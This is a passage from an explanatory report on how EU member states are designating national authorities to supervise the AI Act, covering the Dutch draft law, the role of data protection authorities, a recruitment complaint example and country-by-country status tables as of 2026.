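The draft law of April 2026 follows that general design. According to the Future of Life Institute, it proposes ten sectoral authorities, each acting as both market surveillance and notifying authority. They include the AP, the RDI, the financial markets authority and the central bank. The AP and the RDI would coordinate, and the RDI would be the single point of contact.

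In mid-June 2026 this was still a proposal. A Dutch bill normally goes to the Council of State for advice and then through both houses of parliament, so the law is unlikely to have been in force by December. Until it takes effect, the AP's algorithm directorate can warn and advise but cannot enforce the AI Act.

### Should data protection authorities supervise AI?

The four countries treat their data protection authorities differently. Italy left its authority out of the main designations. Ireland assigned its authority the fields where the EU's stricter independence rule applies. Malta made its data protection commissioner a second supervisor alongside the MDIA, and the Dutch draft would give the AP a major role.

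In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, the joint EU body of data protection authorities, recommended that governments put these authorities in charge of the policing group and consider them for the other listed high-risk uses. Many governments were already moving that way. A year later, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* examined 14 national plans and found that data protection authorities had mostly received market surveillance tasks, though some countries excluded them.

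Data protection authorities have a good case for the role because they are already independent and used to investigating powerful companies and ministries. Most of the listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, also involve personal data, so a separate AI regulator will often examine the same systems as the data protection authority.

But the AI Act is built like a product safety law. It requires systems to be accurate, robust and properly documented, and a privacy lawyer may be no better placed than anyone else to judge whether a lift or a surgical robot meets those requirements. Governments that want to encourage AI also worry that a privacy regulator will mainly see its dangers, but that is a poor reason to prefer a body under the prime minister's control. The argument about technical expertise is stronger, and it supports the Dutch approach of dividing the work by type of system.

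### A bank that screens job applicants

By default, the AI Act makes financial regulators responsible only for AI used in financial services. If a bank uses an AI program to rank job applications and a rejected candidate thinks the ranking was unfair, that default role does not apply, because hiring staff is not a financial service. This mostly settles whether the case belongs to the financial regulator or the one that covers employment.

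| State | Who handles the AI Act complaint | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | ACN | Whether penalty rules are in force |
| Malta | Probably the MDIA, as lead authority | Where its work ends and the data protection commissioner's begins |
| Ireland | The Workplace Relations Commission, through the AI Office | When the Commission gets its enforcement powers |
| Netherlands | Nobody until the law passes | Which of the ten authorities would take recruitment |

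The Irish complaint route is the best documented. Mondaq's *Ireland Publishes Blueprint for National AI Enforcement* lists the Central Bank as responsible for regulated financial services and the Workplace Relations Commission, the state body that hears employment disputes, as responsible for AI in employment. A job candidate with a complaint fills in a form on the AI Office's website. The Data Protection Commission's *How do I report an issue* also directs people to the Office. The Office makes a first assessment, can pass the complaint on and must tell the candidate in writing if it does. The Workplace Relations Commission can then investigate, pass the complaint to another authority or take no further action.

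The Workplace Relations Commission does not yet have supervision and enforcement powers under the AI Act. Its *WRC Role under EU AI Act* explains that further legislation will provide them. Even then, an AI Act complaint would not bring the candidate compensation. The candidate would do well to file a discrimination complaint with the Commission first, because it can lead to compensation and the use of AI can be part of the evidence.

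In all four countries, a candidate rejected today cannot base a complaint on the duties for high-risk recruitment tools, which apply only from 2 December 2027. The ban on inferring candidates' emotions already applies, so a candidate could rely on it if the program analysed video interviews for that purpose.

Some cases will be harder to assign to one authority. A bank might use the same AI system to monitor its traders for market abuse, which is a matter for the financial regulator, and for poor performance, which is an employment matter. In Ireland, the Central Bank and the Workplace Relations Commission could sign a cooperation agreement under which one of them leaves such cases to the other.

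In the Netherlands, the rejected candidate can already complain to the AP about the use of personal data or ask the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for a non-binding opinion on discrimination.

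## The other nineteen member states: authorities, legal status and heads

By mid-June 2026, six of the other nineteen member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Seven had a partial arrangement, and six had designated no authority.

The table is current to 17 June 2026, the date of the Future of Life Institute's overview, except for Denmark, where it is current to November. Some of the bills may have become law since. Denmark's Tanja Franck is the only confirmed current head. A year in brackets means the person led the body in that year and may have left.

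| State | Lead authority and contact point | Notifying authority | Legal basis and status | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | RTR, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator | None named | Government AI package of 2023; proposed | Klaus Steinmaurer, telecoms division (2024) |
| Belgium | BIPT, the telecoms regulator | None named | Coalition agreement for 2025–2029; proposed | Michel Van Bellinghen (2024) |
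| Bulgaria | None named | None named | None | No authority yet |
| Croatia | None named | None named | None | No authority yet |
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Commissioner of Communications | Designated; legal act not confirmed | George Michaelides (2024) |
| Czech Republic | ČTÚ, the telecoms regulator | Office for Standards, Metrology and Testing | Bill; proposed | Marek Ebert (2024) |
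| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | Agency for Digital Government | Law 467 of 2025; designated, but only for banned practices | Tanja Franck, since 1 February 2021 |
| Estonia | None named | None named | None | No authority yet |
| Finland | Traficom, the transport and communications agency | Traficom, the medicines agency and two ministries | Law 1377/2025; designated | Jarkko Saarimäki (2024) |
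| Greece | None named | None named | Bill expected in June 2026 | No authority yet |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | National Accreditation Authority | Government Decree 344/2025; designated | Not confirmed since the April 2026 election |
| Latvia | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | Ministry of Economics | Ministry report; contact point on the Commission's list, the rest proposed | Not confirmed |
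| Lithuania | RRT, the communications regulator | Innovation Agency | Designated; legal act not confirmed | Jūratė Šovienė (2024) |
| Luxembourg | CNPD, the data protection authority | Three bodies | Bill of December 2024; proposed | Tine Larsen (2024) |
| Portugal | ANACOM, the telecoms regulator | None named | Announcement of September 2025; proposed | Sandra Maximiano (2024) |
| Romania | ANCOM, the telecoms regulator | Authority for the Digitalisation of Romania | Government memorandum of March 2026; proposed | Not confirmed |
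| Slovakia | Office for Digital Integrity | Office for Standardisation, Metrology and Testing | Bill; proposed | Not confirmed |
| Slovenia | AKOS, the telecoms regulator | Five bodies, including ministries | Law in force since November 2025; designated | Marko Mišmaš (2024) |
| Sweden | PTS, the post and telecoms regulator | Accreditation board and Medical Products Agency | Government proposal; proposed | Not confirmed |

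### Why telecoms regulators are so common

Ten of the nineteen states have given the lead role to a telecoms regulator or are likely to. Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania and Slovenia have designated theirs. The Czech Republic, Portugal, Romania and Sweden have proposed theirs, and earlier government plans in Austria and Belgium suggest that they will choose theirs too.

The Danish government noted, in an answer on the website of the Danish parliament (Folketinget), that other states' contact points ranged from a newly created authority to existing bodies for cybersecurity, telecoms, digitalisation, consumer rights and data protection.

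Official explanations for preferring telecoms regulators seem scarce, but there are clear practical reasons for the choice. Eight of the ten regulators, all but those of Austria and Cyprus, also coordinate the supervision of online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Many check whether phones, routers and other radio equipment meet EU rules, which is close to what a market surveillance authority does under the AI Act. EU telecoms law already requires them to be independent. Extending a regulator's mandate is also quicker than founding a new authority, which is what Spain and Poland did.

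Telecoms regulators' experience is less useful for other parts of the job. They mostly deal with a limited number of network operators and have rarely had to judge whether recruitment software discriminates against older applicants. They also do not automatically meet the stricter independence rule for policing and similar fields, so a state that relies on one may need a second supervisor for those fields.

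### Denmark: a supervisor for the bans only

When B.T. reported in August 2026 that Denmark had not decided who would supervise the transparency rules, Law 467 had been in force for a year. The report was still correct, because Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025) names supervisors only for banned practices. It divides them among three bodies:

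- the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) for manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, the mass collection of facial images and emotion recognition at work or in education;
- the data protection authority for AI that predicts crimes from a person's profile and for systems that infer traits such as religion from biometric data;
- the Court Administration for the courts' use of AI in their administrative work.

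The courts themselves decide on AI used in judicial work. The Danish law does not cover live facial recognition by the police, because Denmark's opt-out from EU justice policy exempts the country from the AI Act's ban on it.

Denmark's Law 467 was meant to provide a framework for supervising banned systems, according to *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2025), digital minister Caroline Stage Olsen's statement introducing it. According to a consultation letter on the Folketinget website, a new bill would replace the law and cover the whole AI Act. The government scheduled that bill for February 2026, according to the legislative programme published by Folketinget, but the bill lapsed with the March election.

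KL, the municipalities' association, had already warned during the consultation that the plan to have several market surveillance authorities could cause confusion, and had asked for a clear and unified structure (*Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser*).

It is unclear whether the government had reintroduced the bill by December 2026. A different bill, L99, regulates how public bodies may use personal data in AI systems, although Computerworld's *Lovforslag klar* (2026) called it Denmark's new AI law. L99's first reading was due on 3 December.

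Unless parliament has amended it, Denmark's Law 467 also appears to provide no supervisor and no fine for the AI Act's two bans on AI for abusive sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The law predates those bans and lists the banned practices it covers by their letters in Article 5 of the Act. Denmark's ordinary criminal law still applies to people who make or share such images.

To enforce the older bans, the authorities can enter business premises without a court order, test an AI system on the spot, order a company to comply and temporarily stop the supply of a system that may be dangerous. Fines are criminal penalties and normally require a court case, but the digital minister can let the authorities offer a fixed fine to a company that admits the breach.

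In September, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished the first inspections in its new role, of telemarketing and other industries. Call centres are an obvious place to look for software that reads employees' emotions from their voices.

Tanja Franck took over the agency on 1 February 2021, when its English name was still the Agency for Digitisation (2020). She is an economist who previously led the Danish Immigration Service and the competition authority (Agency for Digital Government, *Tanja Franck*). Her deputy, Lars Bønløkke Lê, is responsible for the division that handles digital regulation and supervision (Agency for Digital Government, *Lars Bønløkke Lê*).

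The agency also runs much of Denmark's digital administration, including the national login MitID and the citizens' portal borger.dk. According to its website, it has a project for a generative AI assistant on that portal. If the second law puts the agency in charge of the transparency rules, it may have to check whether users of its own assistant are informed that they are interacting with an AI system.

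### Finland and Sweden

Finland was slower than Denmark to legislate, but its law covers more of the Act. *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), a guide to the national authorities by the law firm Clyde & Co, dates the first draft to October 2024. Law 1377/2025 took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after the EU deadline.

The law extends the tasks of regulators that already supervise products and sectors, such as the Energy Authority and the medicines agency, so a company that makes AI for medical devices can deal with an authority it already knows. Traficom is the contact point for others who do not know which authority to contact. It is also a market surveillance authority and one of four notifying authorities.

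The drawback of this model is that every regulator needs people who understand AI, even small ones that may see only a few cases a year. Finland could reduce the problem by sharing specialists, as Ireland plans to do through its AI Office.

Sweden has proposed a similar system. The Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) would coordinate, and sector regulators such as the Medical Products Agency would supervise their own fields. The Medical Products Agency would also be a notifying authority, together with the national accreditation board. In June 2026 this was still a proposal, so PTS could not yet order companies to do anything under the AI Act.

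### The Baltic states

Lithuania has the most complete arrangement of the three. Its communications regulator, the RRT, is the market surveillance authority and contact point, and the Innovation Agency is the notifying authority. Lithuania has also launched pilot projects for a regulatory sandbox. The Innovation Agency exists to help companies develop new products, so it will have to keep that work separate from its decisions on who may assess those products.

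Latvia is the only one of the nineteen to choose a consumer protection body, the Consumer Rights Protection Centre, as its contact point. The Centre has relevant experience because it already checks the safety of many ordinary products. In a report, the ministry responsible for the AI Act recommends dividing market surveillance among 12 to 14 authorities, a large number for a country of under two million people.

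The legal status of Latvia's authorities is unclear. The April 2026 version of the European Commission's list of contact points includes the Centre and does not mark the decision as awaiting final adoption. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute described the same choice as a suggestion in the ministry's report. Latvia has most likely settled the contact point but not the powers of the other authorities.

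Estonia had designated no authorities by June 2026, and the reason for the delay is unclear. The ADAPT Centre's September 2026 mapping lists it among the states with one central authority. That may reflect a plan rather than a law, since a sixth of the mapping's entries lack a primary source such as a statute or decree.

### Central and south-eastern Europe

Hungary designated its Minister for Enterprise Development as market surveillance authority and contact point in Government Decree 344/2025. The existing National Accreditation Authority approves the assessors, and a Hungarian AI Council gives advice.

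This is hard to reconcile with the independence that Article 70 requires, and harder still with the stricter rule for policing. In March 2025, for example, Hungary's parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, a measure aimed at Budapest Pride. If someone complained that such surveillance broke the AI Act, a minister would be judging their own government's police. Hungary's only fundamental rights authority, the data protection authority, would have to request documents through the same minister.

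The Institute still listed this arrangement in June 2026, so it seems to have survived the parliamentary election in April. This is weak evidence, since an overview of 27 countries may miss a recent change. Hungarian decrees usually identify ministers by their field of responsibility, so after a change of government the task would pass automatically to whoever is in charge of enterprise policy.

Slovenia chose a more conventional model. Its law, in force since November 2025, makes the telecoms regulator AKOS the contact point and one of several market surveillance authorities. Five notifying authorities divide the work by type of AI system. The Commission's April list still marked AKOS as awaiting a final decision, probably because the list was out of date, as the ADAPT Centre notes that EU databases often lag behind national law.

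The Czech and Slovak governments both want their standards and metrology offices to be the notifying authorities, which makes sense because these offices already work on product testing. For market surveillance, the Czech bill gives the main role to the telecoms regulator ČTÚ, while the Slovak bill gives it to an Office for Digital Integrity and assigns some fields to the data protection authority and the justice ministry. If the ministry's fields include AI used by judges, the Slovak government will have to explain how a ministry can meet the stricter independence rule.

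Romania had only a government memorandum in March 2026. It proposes the telecoms regulator ANCOM as market surveillance authority and the Authority for the Digitalisation of Romania as notifying authority. ANCOM will need a law before it can impose fines.

Croatia and Bulgaria had not announced their choice of authorities by June. In Bulgaria, the Ministry of Electronic Governance coordinates the work, and the ADAPT Centre still classed the country's system as undefined in September. Croatia has listed seven fundamental rights authorities and Bulgaria nine, but in June these had no market surveillance authority to send their document requests to.

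### Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg

Austria has not designated an authority, but its AI Service Desk gives advice on the AI Act. The desk is part of RTR, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, and Clyde & Co describe it as a contact point and information hub. A hotel that wants to put a chatbot on its website can learn there what it must tell guests. If the hotel ignores the advice, the desk cannot demand documents, order a change or impose a fine under the AI Act.

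A 2023 government package indicated that the desk would eventually become a market surveillance authority, but this had not happened by June 2026. Austria also had an expert advisory board, a forum for ministries and a forum for interest groups to discuss AI policy.

In their programme for 2025 to 2029, Belgium's governing parties expected the telecoms regulator BIPT to be the main supervisor, but they had not designated it by June 2026. The country's federal structure may make this harder, because a federal regulator may need cooperation from the regions and language communities, which run schools and job-placement services. The AI Act lists high-risk uses in both education and employment.

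The Commission's list includes 19 fundamental rights authorities in Austria and 20 in Belgium, more than in almost any other member state. In June, these authorities had the same problem as those in Croatia and Bulgaria.

Luxembourg is the only one of the nineteen that wants its data protection authority, the CNPD, to lead supervision. Under a bill from December 2024, the CNPD would be the contact point and would supervise most of the listed high-risk uses, as well as any AI system that no sector regulator covers. The EU's data protection authorities recommended this approach in 2024.

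In May 2025, Clyde & Co called the CNPD Luxembourg's "designated competent authority", but the bill to designate it was still pending more than a year later. The bill also names three notifying authorities, one each for accreditation, medicines and data protection in the public sector.

### Cyprus, Portugal and Greece

Cyprus has the simplest system in the EU. The Commissioner of Communications holds every role, so companies and people with complaints deal with only one office. This suits a small country with few AI specialists. But if an AI system turned out to be dangerous after an assessor had passed it, the office that approved the assessor would also investigate, and it might be reluctant to find that its own approval was a mistake. If the role extends to AI used by the police and border guards, the Commissioner must also meet the stricter independence rule.

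In Portugal, the secretary of state for digitalisation announced in September 2025 that ANACOM would be the market surveillance authority and contact point. By June 2026 there was still no notifying authority. Portugal's experience with the Digital Services Act is a reason not to treat ANACOM's role as settled until the law is passed. Portugal named ANACOM as its coordinator under that Act, but in May 2025 the Commission decided to take the country to the Court of Justice because ANACOM still lacked the powers it needed. The Czech Republic and Cyprus faced the same charge over their coordinators.

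Greece had not designated any supervisory authorities by mid-June 2026, but expected to publish a draft law that month. The Ministry of Digital Governance represents the country on the European AI Board and has published information on the AI Act. It is not clear whether the draft has been published or which authority it would put in charge.
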